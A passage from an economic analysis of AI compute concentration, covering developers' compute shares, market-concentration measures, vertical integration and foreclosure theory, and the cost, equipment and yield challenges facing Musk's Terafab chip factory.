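| SpaceX's AI unit | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI probably used the most compute of any developer but owned almost none of it. Google owned about three times as much compute as its AI laboratory, DeepMind, used. The rest went to outside cloud customers, including Anthropic, and to Google's other work, such as choosing which ads to show.

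The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into compute using the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI thinks is 10% likely. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

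The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, because it comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, such as cheaper chips or growth that came late in the year. The estimates for Google and Meta are uncertain because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their chips between AI research and other uses. The range for DeepMind is wide enough that it may well have used more computing power than OpenAI.

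The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install after they are sold. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is six months, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million were running, which would raise the developers' share to 51%. In both cases, a large part of the world's AI compute went to other uses, such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models.

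### How quickly two developers could take over the supply

Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of how this could change. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, slightly more than the 18% that the table implies. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, then their share after $t$ years is

$$s(t) = 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t.$$

The share grows in proportion to $(4/3)^t$, so it doubles every $\ln 2 / \ln(4/3) \approx 2.4$ years. The two companies would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in about five.

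These growth rates come from 2025, and later figures suggest that the share could rise faster. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending triples each year. Since a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, even OpenAI's compute would almost quadruple annually. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new compute added worldwide each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total also grew at that rate while the two developers kept quadrupling theirs every year, their share would reach 40% in a year and a half and 80% in three years.

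Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the available AI compute by 2028, according to a chart in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He forecasts that they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. New chips deliver three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, so whoever gets the newest ones soon has more compute than the owners of older chips.

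The trend is limited because the two developers would need a growing share of new compute. In the first year of Epoch AI's illustration, they would need 30% of all the compute added worldwide. In the year their share rose from 60% to 80%, the world's total would grow from, say, 100 units to 300, while theirs grew from 60 to 240. They would therefore need 180 of the 200 new units, or 90%. Other buyers would surely bid against them long before that. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might also prefer to keep more of their compute for their own models.

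The trend could end earlier for lack of money. Once the two developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep quadrupling only if the world's total does too. Epoch AI calculates that total spending on AI chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The hyperscalers could hardly pay for that themselves, since several already spend more cash than they take in.

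The developers' revenue might also be lower than expected, especially if customers switch to cheaper models with public weights or if Google and Meta catch up. A 40% share by the end of 2028 seems plausible, but 80% seems unlikely without an economic boom or a collapse in demand from everyone else.

### What market shares leave out

A high HHI doesn't show how a market became concentrated. ASML scores 10,000 because other companies gave up on the technology, but a company that had bought all its rivals would score the same. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who warned in 2019 that concentration can rise simply because efficient companies win customers. A seller with a large market share has little power if newcomers can enter easily or if the seller depends on a few big buyers.

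The result also depends on how one defines the market. Measured against all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the five developers' shares contribute only about 325 points to the HHI. If the market consists of these five developers alone, the index is about 2,220, well above the agencies' threshold. Akimitsu replies that the layers with the highest scores are single production steps with few or no substitutes, so their boundaries are hard to dispute. This is convincing for lithography but less so for packaging, because the 90% figure refers to CoWoS, TSMC's own brand of packaging, and Intel offers a competing process.

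Another problem with shares of compute is that H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated speed, which can be quite different from its usefulness. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agentic tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated compute grew 2.6-fold. A company with mostly new chips may therefore be able to run far more AI agents than its share of compute suggests.

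The HHI is calculated separately for each layer, so it doesn't show whether the same companies own several layers. If chips, data centers and AI models each have four suppliers of equal size, the HHI is 2,500 in every layer, whether there are twelve separate companies or only four that each own a quarter of every layer. A developer that loses its data center could turn to three suppliers that don't compete with it if there are twelve companies, but only to competitors if there are four.

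Google is closest to owning every layer. It designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents some of it to competitors and trains its own models, but no single layer's index reflects that combination. Some of its chip production may also be missing from market shares. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025, or about 65%, compared with the 86% in Akimitsu's paper. Part of the gap is probably because Google and Amazon mostly put their own chips into their own data centers, which doesn't count as a sale.

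## Why companies own their suppliers, and how that can shut out rivals

Google's ownership of chips, data centers and AI models is an example of vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. The practice is much older than AI. Newspapers have long owned printing presses, and large airlines built the computer systems that travel agents used to book seats. A company can buy a supplier for good commercial reasons, without meaning to harm competitors, but owning that supplier can later help it shut them out.

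### Making sure of supply

In the current shortage of memory, turbines and data centers, money alone is often not enough to secure supply. In a textbook market, the price would rise until there was enough for everyone still willing to pay it. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the high fixed costs of AI favour companies that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. A company that owns its supplier is safer still, because it decides whom the supplier serves first.

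Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It wants to reduce this dependence through a program called Anthropic Direct, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Partners find the land, electricity and buildings and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion before interest. This gives Anthropic much of the security of ownership. It will still depend partly on its competitors, though, because Google and Amazon are offering it up to a combined $35 billion in infrastructure financing.

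Ownership secures only the stage that a company owns, so a company that buys one supplier may just find itself waiting for another.

### When a supplier changes the terms

A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs a contract but only one afterwards, because it has built its business around that one. The supplier can then demand better terms. Buyers can do the same to suppliers. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed this danger, now called hold-up, in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975).

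*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000. Once the press is in place, the best offer from anyone else is $3,500 a day. The publisher can therefore break its promise and offer just over $3,500, and the owner will probably accept, losing almost $2,000 a day. If no other publisher wanted the press, the owner could only move it elsewhere, where it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs. The publisher could then push the price down to about $2,500.

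The press owner can exploit the publisher too. A daily newspaper can't wait for a new press, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. The lie is hard to prove in court, and even an openly illegal threat may work if a few days without a press would cost the newspaper enough. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers can wait longer and use a printer anywhere in the United States, and they generally don't own presses.

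The general prediction is that companies will own the equipment most specialised to their needs. This assumes that, as equipment becomes more specialised, a company's cost of protecting itself by contract rises faster than its cost of running the equipment itself. Contracts can work well, because they can provide for arbitration or penalties, and a supplier that cheats may lose future business. Ownership has its own problems, because employees, like suppliers, can take advantage of a company that depends on them.

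The risk of hold-up gives AI companies more reason to own some inputs than others. Any developer can use a standard Nvidia chip, so if a tenant leaves during a shortage, the chip's owner can find another. A gas plant beside a remote data center is more like the newspaper's press. If neither has a grid connection, the plant has one customer and the data center has one supplier, and common ownership removes the risk of hold-up for both. A chip production line set up for one company's design is somewhere in between.

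Even a developer that rents standard chips can suffer hold-up if it can't replace them quickly, as in Anthropic's rental of Colossus. Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software makes Anthropic less dependent on each supplier, and probably costs far less than buying one.

### Two markups instead of one

Spengler (1950), in *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy*, gave avoiding a double markup as a reason for integration. When one monopolist sells an input to another, each adds its own markup, and the final price is higher than the price that would maximize their combined profit.

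Suppose one company makes all AI chips and another runs the only AI service, which needs one chip for each unit it sells. A chip costs 20 to make, the service has no other costs, and the price at which customers will buy *Q* units is

$$P = 100 - Q.$$

If the chipmaker charges *w* per chip, the service company earns (100 − *Q* − *w*)*Q*, which is highest when it buys (100 − *w*)/2 chips. The chipmaker can predict this, so it chooses *w* to maximise

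$$(w - 20) \times \frac{100 - w}{2}.$$

The chipmaker's best price is 60 per chip. The service company then buys 20 chips and sells 20 units at 80 each. The chipmaker makes a profit of 800 and the service company makes 400.

If the two merge, the new company pays only the production cost of 20 for each chip. Its profit is (80 − *Q*)*Q*, which is highest when it sells 40 units at a price of 60.

| | Two separate monopolists | One integrated company |
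|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Price | 80 | 60 |
| Combined profit | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Buyers' gain | 200 | 800 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid. The merger benefits both customers and owners. When the separate service company raises its price, it ignores the 40 that the chipmaker loses on each sale that doesn't happen, but the merged company takes that loss into account.

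This benefit disappears if either stage is competitive, because there is then only one markup. Klein and colleagues note that the two companies could also get the same result through a more detailed contract, without merging. The chipmaker could sell chips at cost and charge a fixed fee of between 800 and 1,200. The service company would then sell 40 units at 60, and neither company would be worse off than before. An AI company that uses this benefit to justify buying a supplier therefore needs to explain why a contract wouldn't be enough.

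Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, found a cost that the simple example leaves out. They modelled an AI developer and a separate company that adapts the developer's model for users. The second company earns *θ* each time someone uses the product and pays the developer a fee of *w*. Its most profitable level of effort is

$$Q = \frac{(1+\eta)(\theta - w)}{2c},$$

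where *η* measures how openly the developer shares its tools and information and *c* how expensive adaptation is. If the fee takes half the revenue, a merger that abolishes it doubles the effort, and users get a better product.

But the merged company is committed to its own model, even if a newcomer later offers one that is cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues found that the merger raises profits, consumers' gains and total welfare if the company learns a lot from working with its first model, but can lower all three if it learns little. Their analysis covers software, but a developer that owned a chip factory would run a similar risk, because it would have a strong financial reason to use its own chips even if TSMC's were better.

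### Ways to shut out a rival

Foreclosure means using control of an input to deny it to rivals or sell it to them on worse terms. It works only if the input is a bottleneck. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) gives examples from railways, airlines and other older industries.

A company that owns a supplier can shut out rivals by refusing to sell to them, or by setting a price so high that none of them would pay it. For example, a group of railways owned an important bridge over the Mississippi at St. Louis, together with the terminal, and excluded competing railways. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal.

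Selling on worse terms is harder to detect. The large airlines that owned reservation systems reportedly charged smaller competitors a lot to appear in them, then displayed those competitors' flights where travel agents were unlikely to look. The US aviation regulator tried to impose equal access in 1984. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) lists similar ways an AI company could disadvantage competitors that build products on its models, such as giving them slower responses, lower usage limits and fewer features. The owner of a data center could also install a rival's new chips last. All of these can have innocent causes, so the rival might never know whether the treatment was deliberate.

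An AI company can also keep its best model for selected customers. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about twelve partners because of the model's hacking abilities. Besanson estimates that this excluded 95% of paying customers. Such a restriction gives the partners an advantage, but it may be better for society if the model is dangerous.

Reserving capacity in advance can exclude rivals who never ask for it. Eurotunnel, which owns the rail tunnel between Britain and France, signed a 65-year contract that gave the two national railways all of its capacity for trains. The European Commission asked each railway to give up 25% of its share to newcomers. A company that reserves a tenth of a factory's output for two years and uses it all leaves its rivals plenty of other options, but reserving nearly all the output for decades does not, even if the company expects to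 need it.

Finally, a company can bid up the price of an input that its rivals buy more of than it does. This is called raising rivals' costs, and Besanson traces the idea to Steven Salop and David Scheffman's work of 1983. Suppose two developers each need 100 units of electricity. One generates 80 itself and buys 20, while the other buys all 100. If the first developer signs contracts for extra power and pushes the price up by $1 a unit, its usual 20 units cost $20 more and its rival's 100 units cost $100 more. The rival must then raise its prices or run fewer models, and may lose customers to the first developer either way.

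The first developer can profit without bankrupting its rival, unlike a company that sells below cost to drive out competitors. But the scheme works only while supply grows slowly, because higher prices also encourage companies to build new power plants. Every company that expands quickly pushes up the price of what it buys, so a high bid is very weak evidence of its motives.

### The Chicago objection

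In the late 1970s Robert Bork and Richard Posner, two leading members of the Chicago School of antitrust, argued that the monopolist of an input gains nothing by excluding anyone. To see why, suppose that many companies now run the AI services in the earlier example, and competition prevents them from adding a markup. The chipmaker charges 60 per chip, the services charge 60 per unit, and customers buy 40 units. The chipmaker earns 40 on each chip, or 1,600 in total.

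That is the most anyone can earn in this market. If the chipmaker bought one service company and refused to supply the others, it would still earn 1,600, because the market has only one monopoly profit and the chipmaker can already collect all of it through the price of chips.

Excluding rivals could even reduce the chipmaker's profit. A rival may run its service more cheaply or attract customers who dislike the chipmaker's own product, and the chipmaker can charge for some of that extra value. Competition also helps the chipmaker tell whether its own service is badly run. On this view, a company that buys its customers or suppliers is probably trying to become more efficient. American antitrust practice largely adopted this argument in the 1980s.

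The argument is correct if its assumptions hold, so anyone who claims that an AI company wants to cut off its rivals should first explain why charging them more wouldn't be just as profitable.

### When exclusion can pay

One possible answer is that the monopolist can't keep its price high. Suppose a chipmaker sells 20 chips to each of two service companies for 1,200. The companies sell 40 units at 60 each and break even, while the chipmaker earns 1,600. But after the second company has signed, the chipmaker can secretly sell the first one 30 chips instead of 20. Customers now buy 50 units at 50 each. The first company's sales rise from 1,200 to 1,500, and the ten extra chips cost only 200 to make, so the first company and the chipmaker have an extra 100 to share. The second company loses 200, because it paid 1,200 for chips that now bring in only 1,000.

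A buyer that foresees this won't pay 1,200. Rey and Tirole show that each company will buy the amount that is best for it and the chipmaker together, given what it expects the other to buy. In this example, each buys about 27 chips, the price falls to about 47, and the chipmaker earns only about 1,420. With ten service companies it would earn about 530, because the more competitors it supplies, the harder it is to convince any of them that it won't oversupply the market.

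If the chipmaker buys one service company and refuses to supply the rest, it has no reason to undercut itself. Its profit returns to 1,600, and customers pay 60 instead of 47. Shutting out the other service companies protects a monopoly the chipmaker already had, so the example is compatible with the Chicago view that there is only one profit to collect.

This result requires contracts that are secret or open to private renegotiation. If each buyer could see the other's contract and neither contract could change, the chipmaker would earn 1,600 without excluding anyone. It would also earn that much if a buyer that received an unexpected offer assumed its rival had received the same one, though Rey and Tirole find that assumption implausible when a supplier makes goods to order. AI companies keep most of their supply contracts confidential, but the result also requires a monopoly supplier,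 which is a harder condition to meet. ASML and TSMC, the companies closest to having a monopoly, don't develop frontier models, and the cloud companies that do develop them have several competitors.

Price regulation can give a company another reason to shut out rivals. If a regulator limits what a monopolist may charge for its input, the monopolist may try to make up the lost profit in an unregulated market. Rey and Tirole note that such a company may delay a competitor's connection or make it worse. For example, a utility with regulated grid charges could have a reason to connect its own data centers before anyone else's. This matters less for chips, because chipmakers can set their own prices.

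A supplier may also fear that a customer will become a competitor. A large enough developer can design its own chips or arrange its own data centers, as Anthropic is starting to do. By cutting off such a developer early, the supplier might keep its market to itself for longer, and nothing the customer could pay today would make up for losing that market. Rey and Tirole review similar theories about companies that sell products in bundles. This motive is plausible only if the customer can't grow without the supplier. Otherwise, a refusal would give the customer one more reason to become independent.

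These replies are easily overstated. *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) criticises the research for consisting mostly of proofs that harm is possible, with little about when it is likely. This lets people with a political or commercial interest choose whichever model gives the answer they want.

### Weighing lost fees against lost customers

Besanson goes some way toward meeting that criticism with a model of an AI company that sells access to its models and also competes with the buyers. It gives its own product better service than theirs if

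$$\alpha\, m\, s_U\,[(1 - s_U) + s] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}.$$

The left side is the gain from winning customers. It rises with the company's profit margin *m* and with *α*, the part of a product's quality that comes from the underlying AI service. It also depends on the market shares of the company, *s<sub>U</sub>*, and of each rival, *s*. The right side is the fees lost as rivals leave. It rises with the access fee *p*, with the probability *ρ* that a rival is operating, and with *η*, which measures how readily rivals leave when the quality of their service, *q*, falls.

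The directions of these effects are more reliable than the paper's numbers. Besanson puts the gap in service quality at about 0.27 for Google, on a scale from 0 to 1, with *α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4 and 20 rivals. The paper describes its results as illustrative, but this one doesn't follow from the paper's formula. With those inputs, the left side can't exceed about 0.084, whatever Google's market share, and the gap should be smaller still after subtracting the right side.

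The same trade-off applies to a company that rents out chips. It gains more from slowing down a tenant if its own AI products are profitable and compete closely with the tenant's, but it risks losing more if the rent is high and the tenant can easily leave. SpaceX, which gets more than half of its income from renting out compute, seems to have more to lose than Google. Anthropic's software for moving work between suppliers also protects it, because a supplier that slowed it down could quickly lose its rent.

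A supplier that treats rivals well today may treat them worse later. In a second version of Besanson's model, rivals first spend money fitting their products to one supplier, which makes leaving expensive. The supplier treats everyone equally until they have done so, then worsens the rivals' service to just short of the point where they would leave. The possible damage therefore depends on the cost of switching, just as the printing-press owner's loss depended on the next-best offer.

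### Whether AI raises the stakes

In all these models, a company compares one stream of profit with another. But if the owner of the chips believes that the first company to reach some level of AI will stay ahead for good, delaying a rival by a few months might be worth more than years of rent on the chips.

Developers seem to think timing is very important. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Developers' belief in timing doesn't prove that a lead would last, but owners may act on it even if it is wrong.

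An owner that cares only about money should refuse to rent to a rival if

$$\Delta \times V > R,$$

where *V* is the value of lasting leadership, *Δ* is how much the refusal raises the owner's chance of getting it, and *R* is the income it gives up. Take an annual rent of $37 billion, about what Anthropic will pay SpaceX at the full rate, and suppose that lasting leadership is worth $5 trillion. The refusal would pay if it raised the owner's chance by only 0.74 percentage points. During a shortage it might pay even sooner, because the owner could rent the same chips to someone else and lose only the difference in rent.

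Even this small increase may be hard to achieve. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance of leading and rents chips to a rival with a 20% chance. If the tenant dropped out completely and the others' chances rose in proportion, the owner's chance would increase from 4% to 5%. That would be worth $50 billion, a little more than the rent. But the other 19 points would go to competitors that had given up nothing. A tenant with other suppliers wouldn't drop out but might lose a few months, which would probably raise the owner's chance by much less than 0.74 points. An owner already close to the lead has more to gain, especially if it has only one serious rival.

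The Chicago objection applies here too. In this example, the tenant's 20% chance is worth $1 trillion to it, so it should be willing to pay far more than $50 billion to keep the chips. The owner could then gain more by raising the rent than by refusing to lease them. The objection would fail if the tenant couldn't raise the money, if leadership were worth more to a company with no rivals left, or if the owner wanted leadership for something other than money. A founder who wants to decide how the world uses AI, for example, can't get that from rent, however high. AI could therefore make exclusion more attractive, but mainly to an owner that is close to the lead, expects any lead to last, and cares about more than profit.

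### Why Google and Amazon still sell to Anthropic

Google and Amazon sell large amounts of compute to Anthropic, although its models compete with theirs. This would be strange if they were sure that the leading AI company would stay ahead forever. The sales are probably the best available evidence that, for now, they care more about ordinary profits than about slowing Anthropic down.

Another explanation is that Anthropic can buy from several suppliers, so a refusal by Google might only send Anthropic's money to Amazon or Microsoft. Rey and Tirole found that even an integrated company with the best input will generally sell a limited amount to rivals that could otherwise use an inferior substitute. It earns money from these sales and can still favour its own products. Continued sales are therefore compatible with mild foreclosure, such as keeping the newest chips for internal use. Google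 and Amazon may also learn from supplying Anthropic. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns that its suppliers could "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, and use this to compete with it.

Both companies also own Anthropic stock, so they would lose money if they damaged Anthropic. But Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Such shares would give a supplier part of the profits if Anthropic took the lead, but no vote on what Anthropic did with its models. They would therefore give a supplier that wants control rather than money only a weak reason not to harm Anthropic.

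Concern for their reputation may also restrain them. In 1995 the American telephone company AT&T decided to split off its equipment division, whose major customers included regional telephone companies that were about to compete with AT&T. Rey and Tirole show that such customers may buy elsewhere if they fear that a supplier will favour its own business, and that the supplier can then earn more by selling the division than by keeping it. If Google cut off Anthropic, other developers would hesitate to depend on Google's chips, so Google has a reason to be a fair supplier for as long as it wants their business. A company that expected to win the AI race soon, and to need few outside customers afterwards, would have much less reason to protect its reputation.

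## AI companies and chip factories

A developer that doesn't want to depend on a competitor for chips can try to secure its own. Its options, from least to most control, are to buy chips on the market, reserve production in advance, design its own chip, take a stake in a chipmaker or own a chip factory. The options that give more control usually cost more and take longer.

### Buying and reserving

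SpaceX plans a chip factory but still buys its AI chips. SpaceX (2026) told analysts in August that it would build exclusively on Nvidia's processors, including in the AI satellites it wants to start launching in 2027. It expected to have more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, and Musk thought it might have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 a year later. Buying from Nvidia gets SpaceX good chips without having to make them, but Nvidia decides how many it gets. Musk said he understood that SpaceX would receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's processors in 2027. That would leave fewer for everyone else, so a large enough purchase can hurt rivals even if the buyer owns no factory.

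A company can also reserve chip production by paying a deposit or promising to buy a fixed amount. OpenAI has tried to do this with memory chips. In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply its data centers, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. Letters of intent are usually not binding, so OpenAI may end up with far less.

The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). The buyers don't control how the memory makers run their factories, but while the contracts last, other customers are shut out of that capacity as effectively as if the buyers owned it. Reservations can also help everyone if the supplier uses the money to expand, but so far memory makers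 haven't expanded nearly enough. Musk told the analysts that memory was the limiting factor, with output growing about 20% a year and demand about 200%. His figures are rough and he is a buyer himself, but they agree with the IEA's forecast of a long shortage.

### Designing a chip

Google has used its own TPUs since 2015. It decides how the chip works, Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can print, and TSMC makes the chip. Google can fit the TPU to its own models and decide who else may use it, and it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, which accounts for most of the price of an Nvidia chip.

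In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom agreed to deploy 10 gigawatts of processors designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. According to *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), on the Hungarian trade site HardverFokusz.hu, Anthropic is reportedly turning to Samsung for a chip made with Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Samsung is one of the few alternatives to TSMC for such chips, so the move could make Anthropic less dependent on TSMC as well as on Nvidia.

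A company that designs a chip still has to find a factory to make it. Tesla designed its AI5 chip for cars and robots, and planned to have both TSMC and Samsung make it. Mass production may not start in 2027 as hoped, according to 张 (2026), in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*. One reason is that Tesla's design partner, Global Unichip, gave its scarce TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from customers such as Microsoft and Google. Owning the design didn't guarantee Tesla factory capacity. Having a second supplier helped, since Samsung has already begun trial production of the AI5 in Texas.

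### Taking a stake in a chipmaker

OpenAI could become one of AMD's largest shareholders. In October 2025 it agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI can buy the first shares once it installs the first gigawatt, and the rest as it installs more and AMD's share price rises. But AMD has no chip factories and has to compete with TSMC's other customers for manufacturing capacity.

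Intel owns chip factories, and three large investors took stakes in it in 2025. Nvidia agreed to pay $5 billion for about 4% of the company, at $23.28 a share. SoftBank, a Japanese investor that also owns part of OpenAI, agreed to pay $2 billion. The US government took just under 10%, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised.

None of these shareholders can order Intel to serve one customer first. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and Nvidia's deal covered jointly developed products but did not commit Nvidia to use Intel's factories. A small stake therefore gives less control over chips than a good chip design does, although a majority stake would give far more. An AI company would find it hard to get a majority of Intel's foundry business. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel cheaply, which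 would dilute the other shareholders.

### Terafab's plans and its price

Musk raised the idea of a chip factory at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. Tesla, SpaceX and xAI announced the project, called Terafab, in March 2026, a month after xAI became part of SpaceX. Intel joined in April. The main plant will be in Grimes County, about 70 miles from Houston, and a smaller research fab in Austin will test the production process. Musk says the main plant will be the largest building in the world. At 100 million square feet, it would have more than five times the floor space of the current record holder, in Chengdu, according to *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026).

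SpaceX's *S-1/A* sets a long-term goal of one terawatt of compute hardware a year, measured by the electricity the hardware draws. That is about 500 times the capacity SpaceX expected to have at the end of 2026, and more than the average combined output of all American power plants. SpaceX hopes to run much of the hardware in orbit on solar power.

Terafab has told equipment suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors, according to a Nikkei report cited in *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (吴, 2026). Based on Aschenbrenner's estimate of TSMC's capacity, that total would equal the output of ten of TSMC's largest fabs. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest processors. If each draws one kilowatt, 300,000 wafers a month would yield at most 216 gigawatts of processors a year, well short of a terawatt.

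Published cost figures vary greatly. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, traces the figures released up to July 2026, and two more appeared later.

| Date (2026) | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | About $20 billion | Announcement, as a solar company described it to investors |
| April | $25 billion | Press reports |
| May | $55 billion for the initial phases, $119 billion in total | County hearing notice |
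| June | At least $5 billion by the end of 2030 | Signed agreement with the county |
| August | More than $16.8 billion for the first phase | Texas governor's announcement |
| October | More than $100 billion in the long term | Musk, on Tesla's earnings call |

These figures differ partly because some cover one phase and others cover all of them. The best guide to timing is a set of tax applications that a SpaceX subsidiary filed with the state. The subsidiary expected the site to hold only $40 million of taxable property in 2026 and $176 million a year later. The value would then jump to $4.2 billion in 2028, more than double to $10.7 billion the year after, and peak at about $45 billion in 2036. Taxable value drops as equipment ages, so actual spending would be higher. Cape Fear Advisors calculate about $18 billion by 2030, which fits the governor's figure fairly well. The $119 billion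 is better understood as what SpaceX might spend if every phase goes ahead.

SpaceX has promised much less than it has announced. Spending $4.5 billion would satisfy the $5 billion requirement in its agreement with the county. SpaceX can also leave for any reason on 30 days' notice. Leaving in July would have cost it only a $10 million payment due in August. The cost rises as the plant grows, because SpaceX would have to repay up to three years of tax relief.

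Its partners have promised even less. SpaceX told investors that it had only "a general framework" with Tesla, and that Tesla and Intel were free to leave, according to Electrek (2026). *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla* (Prior, 2026) reports that by December the companies still hadn't agreed who would pay for what. A merger between Tesla and SpaceX would settle that question, and the two companies hope to put one to their shareholders by the end of the year. SpaceX alone owns the subsidiary that applied for the tax relief, and Musk controls 85% of SpaceX's votes. Unless later contracts prevent it, he could therefore decide who gets the chips even without a merger.

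### What a fab owner still has to obtain

A company that owns a fab needs lithography machines, a production process, people who can run it, and a steady supply of materials. *馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年* (范, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that the team at Musk's Terafab asked ASML in the summer about buying as many as 100 of its most advanced machines between 2027 and 2030. At up to $400 million each, 100 machines would cost up to $40 billion. ASML sold 48 such machines to all its customers in 2025. People inside ASML consider Musk's schedule too aggressive, and the company has left most of this possible demand out of its production forecasts.

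Terafab's first ASML EUV machine was due in Austin by the end of 2026 but will now arrive in early 2027 because the test line isn't ready for it, according to an account based on The Information's reporting. 吴 instead attributes the delay to ASML, and the October Tom's Hardware article *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* gives a later date. The first account is more specific and probably more reliable. If it is right, the immediate problem is Terafab's own progress, and faster deliveries from ASML wouldn't solve it.

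Terafab has licensed Intel's 14A manufacturing process, which Intel has not yet used for volume production. In April Musk expected 14A to be "fairly mature" by the time Terafab expanded, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). Intel's staff are also helping to choose equipment, while Musk's team will build and run the plant. This is an advance on the summer, when Cape Fear Advisors could find no binding agreement that committed Intel to anything. But chipmakers introduce a new generation of process every few years, so Terafab will eventually have to license another or develop its own.

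TSMC could have been another source of expertise. In October, HardverFokusz.hu reported that TSMC would not license its process but might help to build and maintain the plant in return for leasing some of its capacity. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Musk denied TSMC would take over Terafab but suggested he might sublease factory space. By December, Musk and TSMC had also discussed a licence, but people involved thought a deal was unlikely because TSMC might insist on leading the project and Musk would probably refuse.

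A licence doesn't guarantee working chips. Production takes hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust or a slight error in any of them can ruin a processor. A simple model of the yield, the fraction of chips that work, is

$$Y = e^{-AD},$$

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose an experienced factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a new one has 0.5. For a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres, the experienced factory's yield is 45% and the new one's is 2%. With 60 processors on a wafer, the first gets 27 working chips and the second gets one. Designers can include spare circuits that make some defects harmless, so real yields are usually better than this. Smaller chips also suffer less. Tesla's AI5 is about half the size, and the same defect rates would give yields of 67% and 14%.

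Engineers reduce the defect rate by finding and fixing thousands of small problems, and few people have done this for the most advanced chips. Tesla has hired Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years at Intel and managed the installation of equipment for its previous generation of chips. About 300 SpaceX and Tesla employees now work on Terafab in Austin. The first phase in Grimes County is supposed to employ 3,000.

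Memory may be an even bigger problem. Intel's 14A process is for making processors, but 70% of the wafers in the 2032 plan are for memory. None of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory is among Terafab's named partners, and none has an obvious reason to train a competitor. Until Terafab finds a memory partner or develops its own process, it will have to buy memory, which Musk considers the scarcest component.

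The plant will also need silicon wafers, specialised chemicals and gases, and equipment from other suppliers. Terafab has reportedly begun ordering from Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron as well as ASML. It can choose between several suppliers for most materials, but a fab stops if one essential chemical runs out.

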